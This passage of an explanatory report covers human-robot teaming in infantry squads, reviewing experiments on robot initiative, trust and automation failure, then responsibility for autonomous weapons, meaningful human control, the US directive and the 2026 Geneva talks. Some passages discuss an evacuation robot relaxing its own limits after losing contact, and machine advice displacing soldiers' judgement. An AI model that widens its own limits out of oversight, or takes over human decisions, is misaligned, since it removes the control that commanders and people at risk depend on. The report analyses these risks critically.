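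*Advanced Intelligence for Autonomous Tactical Behaviors*, from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a rarer example. In a demonstration, a team of robots had to reach a target location without being detected by opposing forces, starting with limited information about their surroundings. This does require tactical judgement, because the best route depends on what an enemy might see as well as on where a vehicle can drive. The laboratory calls the demonstration a breakthrough. One demonstration can establish that robots are able to do something like this, but not how often they would succeed or whether soldiers steering them would have done better.

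In Ukraine, people still make the tactical judgements. Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields* describes an assault in the summer of 2025 in which Ukrainian soldiers steered several small wagons full of explosives towards a Russian trench. A drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way, and one wagon drove in and blew up. The operators held the others back and watched. A sheet of cardboard then appeared above the trench with a message that the men inside wanted to surrender, and two Russian soldiers climbed out and walked to the Ukrainian lines. A machine controlling the next wagon would have had to decide to wait and then understand the message.

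## How initiative affects reliability and team performance in experiments

Armies seldom compare hand-driven and self-driving robots over the same ground. Experimenters can, though usually with students and games rather than soldiers in combat. Most of the machines they used before 2025 were much less capable than today's, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The differences between ways of dividing work between people and robots are probably still more useful, because they depend partly on human attention and memory, which have not changed.

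### Letting the robot lead

*Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) reports an Idaho National Laboratory experiment on whether a person or a robot should do the driving. It compared two ways of controlling a small wheeled robot that the operator could not see. In "safe mode" the person steered with a joystick, and the robot intervened only to avoid collisions. In "shared mode" the robot found its own way, and the person could redirect it briefly with the joystick. Safe mode still left the robot some initiative, so the experiment did not test pure teleoperation.

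In the first experiment, 107 visitors to a science exposition had 60 seconds to find up to five objects among office dividers and pylons, with no practice beforehand. They were 3 to 78 years old, with an average age of 14. Those who let the robot lead found 2.87 objects on average, 22 percent more than the 2.35 found by those who steered it.

A later experiment used 20 teams of six, mostly high school students. In each team, two people drove, two worked the camera and two read a map. Together they had to find three mannequins in a maze.

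| Average per team | Person steers | Robot leads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find all three | 641 seconds | 467 seconds | 27% less |
| Steering errors | 25.1 | 16.8 | 33% fewer |

An error here meant pushing the joystick towards an obstacle the robot had already detected. Bruemmer and colleagues split the work among six people to test whether a robot's initiative helps only an overloaded operator, and found that it helped these teams too.

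Trained soldiers might gain less, because none of these people had practised steering, and Brooks found that untrained operators benefited most from a computer's help. The arenas were also indoors, and Bruemmer, Boring and colleagues warn in *I call shotgun!* that most autonomous robot behaviours are not robust and often get worse in unstructured surroundings.

The robot's initiative caused trouble when people did not expect it. In an early version, the robot tried to free itself whenever it got stuck, and confused operators fought it for control. The designers then made it ask permission first. They also had 64 visitors to a science centre steer the robot for three minutes using either live video or a three-dimensional map that the robot built as it went. People explored about as much with either, but those with the map made 23 percent fewer errors. The map display needed 64,000 bits a second,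 while the video alone needed 3 million, so a squad might still receive the map when walls nearly cut off the signal. The map would not show a tripwire that the robot's laser had missed.

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) reports two experiments modelled on disaster response, one with a simulated robot and one with a real robot. Operators who could switch between levels of autonomy during the task navigated better than those who had only one level, such as pure teleoperation.

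Another experiment varied who assigned the work. In a simulated base defence, 24 people each ran four half-hour missions with unmanned vehicles and a teammate, which was human for some and software for others. The operator directed the teammate in half of the missions, and each had a standing role in the other half. Standing roles improved every performance measure and reduced workload, probably because the operator no longer had to assign every task. A squad leader similarly gives each team a sector to watch. Teams performed equally well with human and software teammates, although people trusted the human teammates more and exchanged more messages with them.

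### Calling a machine a teammate

Nass and colleagues' desktop experiment showed that people warm to a computer if they believe they share its result. *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, 2017) tested whether such warmth improves the team's work. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), the final report of an Air Force project, details the two experiments.

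In the first experiment, 60 people defended ships against missiles in a US Navy training game, alongside a partner they believed to be either a person or a machine. Half were told that the partner was a teammate, and half that it was a tool they could direct or bypass. Calling the partner a teammate improved six of ten measures of attitude, including trust, cohesion and confidence, but had no significant effect on game scores.

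The second experiment involved another 60 people. Before the mission, half set goals and clarified roles with their partner, while the other half played a cooperative version of Tetris with theirs. Those who set goals and clarified roles did better on all three scoring measures and nine of the ten attitude measures. The gain in scores did not depend detectably on whether the partner seemed to be human. Shaw reports which differences were statistically significant but not how large they were, so the results don't show how much time a platoon should spend on the exercise.

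Shaw attributes the result to the improved social relationship between the partners. A simpler explanation is that discussing roles and goals gets people thinking about the task before it starts, while playing Tetris does not. Either way, a sergeant who introduces a robot as "your new teammate" will probably change how soldiers feel about it, but discussing who covers which doorway is more likely to affect their performance.

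*Who/What Is My Teammate?*, an experiment with a simulated emergency-response centre, also found that how well team members thought they understood each other did not predict their performance. Teams made up only of AI scored highest, followed by teams mixing people and AI, and then all-human teams. However, a simulated control room suits software because all the information is already on the computer.

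### Robots that share what they know

Robots with the same amount of initiative can differ greatly in usefulness. In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020) gave two robots the same rules for acting on their own and varied only whether the robots drew on a common store of knowledge.

Participants played an astronaut in virtual reality. Their main job was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover announced them, once a minute. Meanwhile, tubes in three wings of the spacecraft kept getting damaged. The astronaut had to switch off a damaged tube before one of two robots could repair it. The robots looked for damage by themselves, went to the worst tube first, and told the astronaut if that tube was still on.

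Without the common store, a robot learned what the other had done only if the astronaut told it, which people rarely did. Both robots would then end up in the same wing, or one would spend 30 seconds travelling to a wing that the other had just finished.

| Result | Separate knowledge | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Map accuracy | 63% | 81% |
| Time the team kept going | 516 seconds | 689 seconds |
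| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |
| Participants who earned a bonus | 4 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The overall score was accuracy multiplied by time. The two groups' averages differed by about 1.3 standard deviations, a large effect, and sharing accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in scores. Workload ratings hardly changed, probably because people used the attention they saved to get more done.

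The sample was small, and the researchers excluded 10 of the 36 people they recruited. They excluded two for technical problems and eight for results so poor that they concluded these people had not followed instructions. Excluding people for poor results can distort a comparison if one condition produces more poor results. The explanation for the gain is still convincing. Two robots searching a row of houses would waste time in the same way if their squad leader had to tell each one which rooms the other had cleared. To share that information directly, they would need a working link, and jamming would leave them in the same position as the robots with separate knowledge.

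### Speaking before anyone asks

A long series of experiments in the United States put a "synthetic teammate", a software pilot, into a three-member crew that flew a simulated drone to photograph ground targets. A navigator planned the route, a photographer took the pictures, and all three communicated by text. Each needed information from the others. For example, the pilot needed the height and speed limits for the next target, and the photographer needed the aircraft at the right height.

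Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and Christopher Myers (2018) compared 30 of these crews. Ten had the software pilot, ten had an ordinary participant as pilot, and ten had an experimenter who played an expert pilot and passed on information at the right moments. The crews with the expert pilot did best. Crews with the software pilot matched the ordinary human crews in overall mission performance, but they handled individual targets less efficiently.

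In a related analysis, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2017) separated messages that offered information from messages that requested it. Crews whose members offered more information without being asked tended to be more aware of the situation and to perform better, and crews with the software pilot offered less. This is a correlation, so good crews may simply have had more attention to spare for helping each other. The expert pilot's results still suggest that well-timed messages matter, although an expert also flies better.

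The software pilot of that period had trouble with ordinary language, which current models handle easily. Volunteering information at the right time is a separate skill. A robot can answer every question correctly and still let a team walk into a courtyard where it has detected mines, because nobody asked about the courtyard.

### What a robot should reveal

A robot that volunteers information has to leave most of it out. The Army Research Laboratory's work, which Barnes and colleagues summarise, sorts what a machine might reveal about a decision into levels. Here they are with messages from the robot at the two-storey house:

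| What the robot reveals | Example |
|---|---|
| Its plan | "Going to the east window." |
| Its reasons | "There is a wire across the front door." |
| Its forecast | "I expect to be inside in 40 seconds." |
| Its uncertainty | "I am 70 percent sure the room is empty." |

One experiment used a simplified version of a system for defending a base with air, ground and sea vehicles. In each of 24 scenarios, participants chose between two plans, one of which the software recommended. The recommendation was right in 63 percent of the scenarios, so always accepting it would have led to about nine wrong choices. When the software also explained its recommendation, people accepted fewer bad recommendations and rejected fewer good ones. Performance improved further as the software provided more information, and trust rose when it added forecasts, including how uncertain they were. The extra information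 did not slow people down or increase their workload.

A second experiment tested the effect of uncertainty information separately. People made better decisions when they knew how uncertain the software's recommendations were, mainly because they rejected more of the bad ones, but their trust ratings did not rise significantly. This is a good outcome, since the information is meant to improve decisions, and learning that a recommendation is uncertain is no reason to trust the software more.

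The Autonomous Squad Member project studied a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad and adapts to its tactics. In the first experiment, people trusted the robot more when it showed its reasons, but not when it added forecasts and uncertainty. In a follow-up, forecasts improved both trust and awareness of the situation, but uncertainty still added nothing. Barnes and colleagues consider the value of showing uncertainty unclear, especially for this robot. Time may explain the difference from the base-defence result, because someone comparing two plans at a desk can use a percentage, while someone watching a robot move through a street may have to act before working out what it means.

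More explanation can also do harm. In simulated convoys, an assistant called RoboLeader suggested route changes while the operator watched for threats. Short text explanations made operators less likely to follow bad suggestions, but superfluous information worsened their performance. The message "Wire at door, trying east window" gives a squad leader the robot's plan and reason in six words. A forecast is worth adding when the leader needs it to time an action, such as sending a team across the street.

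### Trust that matches reliability

In *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013) argue that the aim should be calibrated trust rather than simply more trust, meaning that soldiers' reliance on a robot should match how reliable it is at the task. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse, such as sending a soldier to check a doorway that the robot could have checked more safely.

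A robot's early record affects how people judge its later errors. Ososky and colleagues describe an experiment with a diagnostic aid whose accuracy fell from 100 to 80 percent. Its users rated it as less reliable than other people rated an aid that had been 80 percent accurate all along. A robot that performs perfectly in demonstrations may therefore lose more trust at its first mistake than one that soldiers have already seen fail. In another experiment they describe, people who were warned about a robot's limits lowered their opinion of it less when it made errors. A unit could easily apply both results by including the robot's typical failures in its training.

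One bad machine can also damage trust in good ones. In an experiment that Shaw reports, 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some of the students, one drone was right only 70 percent of the time, while the other three were always right. Unless they knew the accuracy rates, these students gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked their work about equally often. The drones' average accuracy was 92.5 percent, which is too high for the bad drone and too low for the others. Students who received the accuracy rates and feedback on each answer rated the drones more realistically, but their decisions hardly improved. A squad leader with four robots may likewise start ignoring warnings from all of them because one keeps mistaking washing lines for tripwires.

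Higher stakes can push people towards disuse. Shaw gave 30 people $50 each and told some they would lose $10, and others $40, if they performed badly in a simulated air battle. A machine partner defended a zone of its own. Those who could lose $40 took over in the partner's zone more often, even though destroying a high-value enemy there themselves earned them only 30 points, compared with 50 if the machine did it. They let fewer enemies through but did not score significantly higher. The temptation to take over from a robot that is doing well would presumably be much stronger under fire.

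### When automation fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave people the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. People must watch a machine that seldom fails, which they do badly, and then take over when it does, with little practice at doing the job by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

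Ground robots fit this description. Ososky and colleagues cite a 2005 review that found they averaged 6 to 20 hours between failures. Current robots are probably more reliable, but even at the 2005 rate, a soldier who used a robot for an hour a day would face a failure only once every 6 to 20 days. A soldier who steers the robot all day at least gets practice driving it out of awkward places.

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey (2014) tested the idea by pooling 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it did worse and were less aware of what was going on. The harm increased most when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. By this measure, a robot that reports a wire and lets the leader pick another entrance is safer than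 one that picks the entrance and goes in.

The times from Bruemmer's maze can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a search takes 641 seconds with a person steering and 467 seconds with the robot leading. The person gets the robot stuck in 5 percent of searches and needs 120 seconds to free it, so the average with a person steering is:

641 + 0.05 × 120 = 647 seconds

When a robot-led search fails, the operator was not following closely. He or she first has to notice the failure, work out where the robot is and what it was trying to do, and then drive it out. If this takes 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, the average with the robot leading is:

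467 + failure rate × 900

The two averages are equal when the failure rate is 180 ÷ 900, or 20 percent. Above that rate, robot-led operation takes longer on average than steering by hand. The table gives the robot-led average for other recovery times, for comparison with the 647-second average for steering by hand.

| Robot-led searches that fail | 15 minutes to recover | 30 minutes to recover | 60 minutes to recover |
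|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 512 seconds | 557 seconds | 647 seconds |
| 10% | 557 seconds | 647 seconds | 827 seconds |
| 20% | 647 seconds | 827 seconds | 1,187 seconds |

If operators lose their steering skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge warns, and recovery takes 30 minutes instead of 15, the robot-led mode stops being worthwhile at a failure rate of 10 percent instead of 20. A robot that stops as soon as it is in trouble and reports its location and why it stopped might cut recovery to five minutes. The robot-led mode would then be worthwhile up to a failure rate of 60 percent.

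Average times also don't show how often a search will finish late, which matters most to a leader with a timetable. Suppose the rest of the platoon will move in 15 minutes, whether or not the search is finished. A hand-steered search that gets stuck takes 761 seconds, which is still in time. A robot-led search that fails and needs 15 minutes to recover takes 1,367 seconds, which is almost eight minutes late. With a failure rate of 5 percent, giving the robot the initiative makes the search more than two minutes faster on average but makes the squad less dependable, because the robot-led search is late one time in 20 and the hand-steered search is never late.

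### Newer machines that adapt and disagree

In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), 119 people worked with an agent that learned to adapt to its partner's strategy and with two other agents. Teams scored significantly higher with the adaptive agent than with either of the others, but the choice of agent accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in scores. Shared knowledge had a much larger effect on the spacecraft.

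*NestRL* (2026) describes an agent trained to adapt to people who are also adapting to it. In a cooking game, 25 people played with this agent and with an older one. Their results improved over the rounds with the new agent but stayed fairly flat with the old one. They also felt less time pressure with the new agent and rated it as more adaptive. As Klein and colleagues warned, a machine that keeps adapting can become harder to predict, and a few rounds of a game are too short to show whether that would cause problems for a squad over months.

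Language models allow researchers to test a machine teammate that argues. In *Out of sync* (2026), 17 teams of undergraduates worked with a language model called Alex Ivy in five weekly sessions. In some teams, it challenged quick agreement and raised points the students had missed. In others, it drew in quiet members and acknowledged overlooked contributions. Students rated the supportive version as less helpful in every session. They apparently valued help with the problem more than help with group dynamics, although these ratings do not establish that the challenging version led to better answers. A squad leader would probably also prefer a robot that challenges the team's thinking, but only before combat begins.

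Companies have begun to try such agents in ordinary work. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes one that joined the chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a technology company. It produced over 11,000 responses in five months, or about five per team each working day. This count doesn't measure how much the agent helped, but five messages a day is a small load for an office and might be reasonable for a squad in camp.

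### What the reviews found

The literature is larger than these examples suggest. *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature*, by O'Neill and colleagues, found 76 articles that met its conditions. Many products sold as teammates would not meet these conditions, which required the machine to have some autonomy, fill a role of its own and work interdependently with people towards a shared goal.

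Chung, Holder and colleagues, in *Developing a Team Classification Scheme for Human-Agent Teaming*, analysed 68 experiments and found that they used only 25 testbeds. That is an average of almost three experiments per testbed, so an oddity in one simulator or game can appear in several apparently independent results.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), compared each combination with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations, although it did better than people alone. Suppose a soldier finds 70 percent of the hidden vehicles in a set of photographs and software finds 80 percent. If they find 77 percent together, the software has helped the soldier, but it would have found more vehicles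 alone.

The average combines two opposite results. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better at the task, but adding people tended to make things worse when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. For the Marine fire team, this suggests that soldiers should seldom second-guess the robot about where a shot came from, because its sensors are better at that, but should treat its assessment of whether a figure is an enemy as one more clue, because soldiers are better at recognising people.

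The comparison does not settle whether a squad should have robots, because in most of these experiments the person and the AI worked on the same decision. A robot in a squad can do a separate job, such as checking a cellar while the soldiers watch the street. Short experiments may also underestimate what people and AI can do together. *Out of sync* cites recent work concluding that this happens when people have no chance to learn over repeated sessions. Soldiers who train with a robot for months should learn when to overrule it far better than a volunteer does in an hour.

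### Students, simulators and soldiers

Most of the people in these experiments were students or museum visitors. They sat in safe, quiet rooms for between a minute and a few hours and stood to lose $40 at most. A tired soldier under fire has much less attention to spare. A robot that acts on its own initiative may therefore be more useful in combat than in the laboratory, and detailed explanations may be less useful. Failures would probably do more harm too, since recovering from them takes attention. The simulated failures came from faulty software or the experimenter's script, not from an enemy who had studied the robot and was trying to make it fail.

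Army researchers asked infantry soldiers for their opinions of the planned squad robot, which the soldiers had to imagine. Eleven of 12 junior soldiers liked the idea, and they said they would completely trust it to scout routes and check for bombs. Six soldiers with more experience, mostly staff sergeants, were less enthusiastic and doubted that it could help without a full-time operator. Neither group trusted it to fire a weapon without a person involved.

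In 2020, twelve soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, fired live ammunition from robotic vehicles that they controlled from inside another vehicle. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that three of the four crews scored at least 600 points out of 700. The fourth, a crew of novices, scored 299. Despite the high scores of most crews, operators rated the robots' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and gunners rated it at 3.50. Soldiers also chose to do many tasks by hand, even after substantial training.

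The gunners also gave the self-driving function a low rating, although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have picked up the operators' opinion. If so, distrust can spread through a crew without any new evidence. The operators' low trust may have been justified, though, because the vehicles were early prototypes with technical faults, and safety rules limited their speed when they drove themselves.

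## Who is responsible for a machine's judgement

If a soldier steering a robot by joystick runs over a child, the soldier is responsible, much as a truck driver would be. If a rifleman shoots a prisoner, the rifleman is responsible, and so is a squad leader who ordered the shooting or knew about it and did nothing. A robot partner differs from both cases because it chooses how to carry out an order, so its acts are not simply the leader's, but no court can put it on trial.

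### The responsibility gap

Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow gave one of the best-known versions of the argument in a 2007 article, "Killer Robots". It has roughly these steps:

1. It is wrong to fight a war in a way that leaves nobody responsible for wrongful deaths.
2. People are responsible only for what they could control or reasonably foresee.
3. The designers of a machine that chooses for itself cannot foresee everything it will do, and may have warned the army about this.
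4. The commander who sends the machine out does not control which target it picks.
5. The machine itself cannot be responsible, because nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment.
6. If such a machine wrongly kills someone, then, nobody is responsible, so armies should not use it.

Hepworth and colleagues, who want machines to follow a commander's intent, reply that a chain of human decisions always lies behind a machine's act. Engineers choose what the machine learns from, officials certify it, a commander deploys it and a leader gives it an order. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, beginning with the political decision to go to war.

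This reply weakens steps 3 and 4. A commander who cannot foresee exactly what a robot will do can still foresee that it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose testers find that an armed robot attacks a civilian by mistake once in 1,000 engagements, and the army uses it in 5,000. Whoever approved its use accepted about five such attacks, although nobody chose the victims.

It is harder to say who should answer for any one of the five. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) gives the example of a system that learns to recognise riflemen by the long thin object they carry, and so attacks a civilian on crutches. The engineer used the pictures available, the tester found an error rate within the limit, and the squad leader used the robot as the manual allowed. Each contributed a little to the attack and may have acted reasonably, a situation ethicists call the problem of many hands.

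The squad leader is the easiest of these people to blame, because he or she gave the last order. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against making a person the scapegoat for a badly designed system that gave them too little time or information to step in. This is called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Sparrow now expects the law to settle the matter. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) suspect that it will assign responsibility to a human further up the chain of command, whether or not this answers the moral question. Squad leaders would then at least know their legal position, and senior officers would have a reason to test a robot properly before issuing it.

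The problem remains even if the robot is unarmed. Suppose the robot at the two-storey house reports that a back room is empty, and a soldier throws in a grenade that kills a family. The soldier threw it, but only because of the robot's judgement. Whether the soldier is to blame depends on how reliable such reports usually are, how much uncertainty the robot reported, and whether there was time to check.

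### Meaningful human control

The usual proposal for keeping people responsible is meaningful human control. Definitions vary, but Hepworth and colleagues draw four common components from earlier work:

- **Training and information.** Operators have enough experience with the system to make informed decisions, and it gives them clear and reliable information.
- **Power to intervene.** They can change what it is doing, switch it off or stop it from attacking a particular target, and have enough time to understand the situation first.
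- **Tested predictability.** Designers have tested the system extensively and it behaves reliably.
- **Accountability.** People answer for the system at every stage, from the first design until the army retires it.

Together these components would close much of the gap. Testing helps designers foresee more, while information and the power to intervene give the commander back some control. The components only work in combination. A soldier with a stop button and a frozen video picture can intervene but has no good basis for deciding whether to.

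Under Van Diggelen and colleagues' definition, humans make all moral decisions, meaning those that affect values such as life, safety or privacy. Machines make none, though they may carry out moral decisions that people have already made. A guided torpedo, for example, carries out a decision made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound is a less clear case, and a vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is less clear still. A robot that fires at the window its squad leader pointed to is like the torpedo, while one told to deal with any threat in the street is like the vessel.

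This definition covers far more than weapons. If a family lives in the two-storey house, sending a camera into their bedroom affects their privacy, so a person should decide whether to do it. Taken literally, the rule would require a robot to ask a person before going through many doors.

### Too tight or too loose

Hepworth and colleagues object that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who micro-manage them. They find it paradoxical to buy an autonomous system and then restrict it so that a person can always supervise it. They therefore prefer meaningful human command.

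The objection applies to a person watching a screen all day, but meaningful human control does not require this. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish real-time control, which a person exercises when a moral problem arises, from prior control, which happens beforehand. In their example, before a surveillance drone takes off, a commander forbids it to fly low over civilians. The drone needs no radio link to obey. Prior control is very close to an order that states limits in advance, so the two camps disagree less about supervision than about what a machine should do in situations the order did not cover.

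That is where command by intent is weakest. Prior control gives people more time to think, but the earlier they decide, the less they know about the situation the machine will face. If an armed robot relaxed its limits when it lost contact, as the evacuation robot did, it would have the widest choice of targets just when nobody could stop it. An army could avoid this by giving a robot that loses contact a wider choice of routes, but never of targets.

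Hepworth and colleagues would also base accountability on the whole unit's controls and norms, rather than on one person's ability to override the machine. This is fairer to a squad leader who could not see what the robot was doing, but it worsens the problem of many hands unless the unit records who set each limit and who approved the robot for the job.

### Soldiers and a robot dog

Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO asked soldiers what kind of control they wanted. The study used a dog-shaped robot similar to Boston Dynamics' Spot, with cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers. It carried no weapon, because the Dutch defence ministry did not envisage arming such robots. The researchers gave it the abilities they expected robots to have in about eight years.

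In the scenario, an explosion hits a block of flats in a fictional country, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five robots. The situations include a robot working out of sight, searching a house partly by itself, helping to decide which casualties need treatment first, and losing its network connection.

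Eight soldiers walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality, then returned a week later for a workshop on the values that mattered to them in such a mission. Several thought human control was important but did not want the extra work of approving many of the robot's actions. For example, if each of five robots needed approval every two minutes and each answer took 10 seconds, answering would take up 42 percent of one soldier's time. The researchers concluded that more decisions should be made before the mission.

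The soldiers also felt less in control when they did not know what an out-of-sight robot was doing. A good display could help with that without requiring them to approve anything. The soldiers wanted robots to play a supporting role and people to remain responsible, and they considered human judgement critical in sorting casualties. One reason for caution was that the robot's cameras were only 70 centimetres above the ground, so it could miss a victim whom a standing person would see.

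They expected trust in the robots to grow slowly and be lost quickly. They also said that an enemy who spots a robot dog will expect soldiers to follow, which is a good reason to keep it out of a covert search, however well people control it.

The study was an early design exercise with no comparison group, so it cannot show that any form of control prevents mistakes. Its eight participants are also too few to represent an army. Their complaints are still useful because they show that these soldiers wanted more information about what the robots were doing but fewer questions from them, which suits a robot that reports often but rarely asks anything.

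### The American directive

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2023 version, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, treats a weapon as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

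The word "appropriate" allows a wide range of human control. A person might approve every shot, or might only choose the area and the hour in which a weapon may search for targets. The directive does not always require control as tight as that at Fort Knox, where the operator had to approve any attack by the four RACER vehicles.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Exceptions include supervised guns that defend a base against sudden attack. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. For armed uncrewed vehicles that attack only what an operator has selected, the 2012 version added that a vehicle that loses its signal must not select new targets by itself, which is the opposite of what the evacuation robot did with its route.

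The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, such as cargo carts, camera robots or ambulance robots, even if they use a great deal of judgement.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The expert group in these talks moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

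Pakistan explained the terms "judgement" and "control" in 2025, according to Hankyoreh 21. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on that judgement by starting, stopping or changing the attack. A squad leader whose armed robot has lost its signal may still be able to judge an attack but can no longer act on that judgement.

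"Context-appropriate" raises the same question as "appropriate" in the American directive. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects a target. If they can, a well-written order might be enough.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a late argument over word order. The report refers to "control and human judgement", although Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to make "human" apply to both words. Portugal and Pakistan were among those who feared that the new order would allow a machine to exercise control. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control.

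The group also dropped several safeguards from the June draft. According to Hankyoreh 21, these included a limit on the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself and a clause that allowed only a person to make or approve substantial changes to its targets or mission limits. That clause would have stopped an armed robot from relaxing its own limits in a dead zone. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the American and Russian delegations also removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack.

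Some of the objections had substance. Türkiye argued that nobody can expect absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that it was asking only for predictability, not absolute predictability. The United States said that one deleted clause, which banned weapons whose effects users could not foresee and limit, repeated another clause.

The loss of the word "traceable" matters most for the responsibility gap. A delegate from the University of Nottingham had defined traceability as keeping records of a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct events. Replying that a chain of people is always responsible does little to help an investigator who cannot find out which of them made the mistake. An army can still require its robots to keep such records.

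The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and lethally attack a target without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls the report a diplomatic breakthrough but points out that this wording is very broad. It could include even sensors that might contribute to an attack. If a squad's unarmed scout robot sends the position of a suspected enemy straight to an armed robot that then fires, the two could count as an autonomous weapon. They probably would not if the scout reports to the squad leader, who decides whether to fire.

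Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), considered the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, which a conference in November could have started. A clear majority of countries backed a plan to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how countries weakened the plan overnight in a closed meeting. By about two in the morning they were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still objected, and at half past three "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were removed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

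The final decision is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Any country can block consensus, so new binding rules from these talks seem unlikely soon. The existing law of war still applies, so attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause excessive civilian harm, whatever part a machine plays in the attack.

### Machines that direct people

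All these rules assume that people direct machines. Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, uses the term "centaur warfighting" for teams that combine human judgement with a machine's speed and sensors. A centaur has a human head on a horse's body, which implies that the human leads. One of his examples is a computer-controlled gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells but needs a person to authorise each target.

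Sparrow and Henschke expect many teams to look more like a minotaur, with a machine as the head and people as the body. AI is improving faster at planning and recognising targets than robots are at climbing stairs or loading guns, so it may be easier to replace the person who decides than the person who carries things. In Amazon's warehouses, software already tells workers what to collect and where, and they could not find the goods without it.

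An infantry squad could reach the same point without anyone ordering it to. Suppose a soldier's headset combines pictures from drones, satellites and other soldiers' cameras, and marks a figure as a threat. The software has more information than the soldier, and ignoring it might get someone killed. People also tend to trust a system too much when it has usually been right. Sparrow and Henschke argue that the headset's advice would eventually have the force of an order. They suspect that Scharre's gun is already a minotaur, because its operator will hardly ever overrule it.

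US Army doctrine allows only a person to command, but a squad leader who accepts every suggestion from a machine has in practice handed it the decision, while remaining formally responsible. At the two-storey house, a leader who has approved 200 proposed entrances in a row is unlikely to think hard about the next one, even if it is the east window in front of the squad's own machine gun.

The soldiers at Fort Carson deferred far less to their robotic vehicles, but those were early prototypes, and people might come to trust software that gives good advice every day.

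Sparrow and Henschke do not think armies should necessarily resist letting machines direct soldiers. Such a machine might prevent friendly fire and find threats sooner. The main moral objection is that it would treat people as mere tools, but they note that soldiers already agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and that human commanders also send people to die. They still find it hard to dismiss the sense that something is wrong with giving a machine that authority. They add that anyone who thinks it wrong for machines to tell people what to do will struggle to explain why machines may kill people.

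Future officers seem to share some of this unease. In a 2024 survey by Paul Lushenko and Sparrow, which Hepworth and colleagues cite, American military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed the robots than in one where the machine gave directions. The cadets had not yet served in either kind of team, and they might change their minds if more soldiers survived in teams directed by machines.

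### What a squad's robot may decide

The American directive and the Geneva report are both about weapons, and the report is not binding. For an American squad, they leave a robot's judgements in roughly this position:

| Judgement | Example | Position |
|---|---|---|
| How to move | Going round a blocked alley | Open to an unarmed robot |
| When to warn or propose | Reporting a wire, suggesting another entrance | Open |
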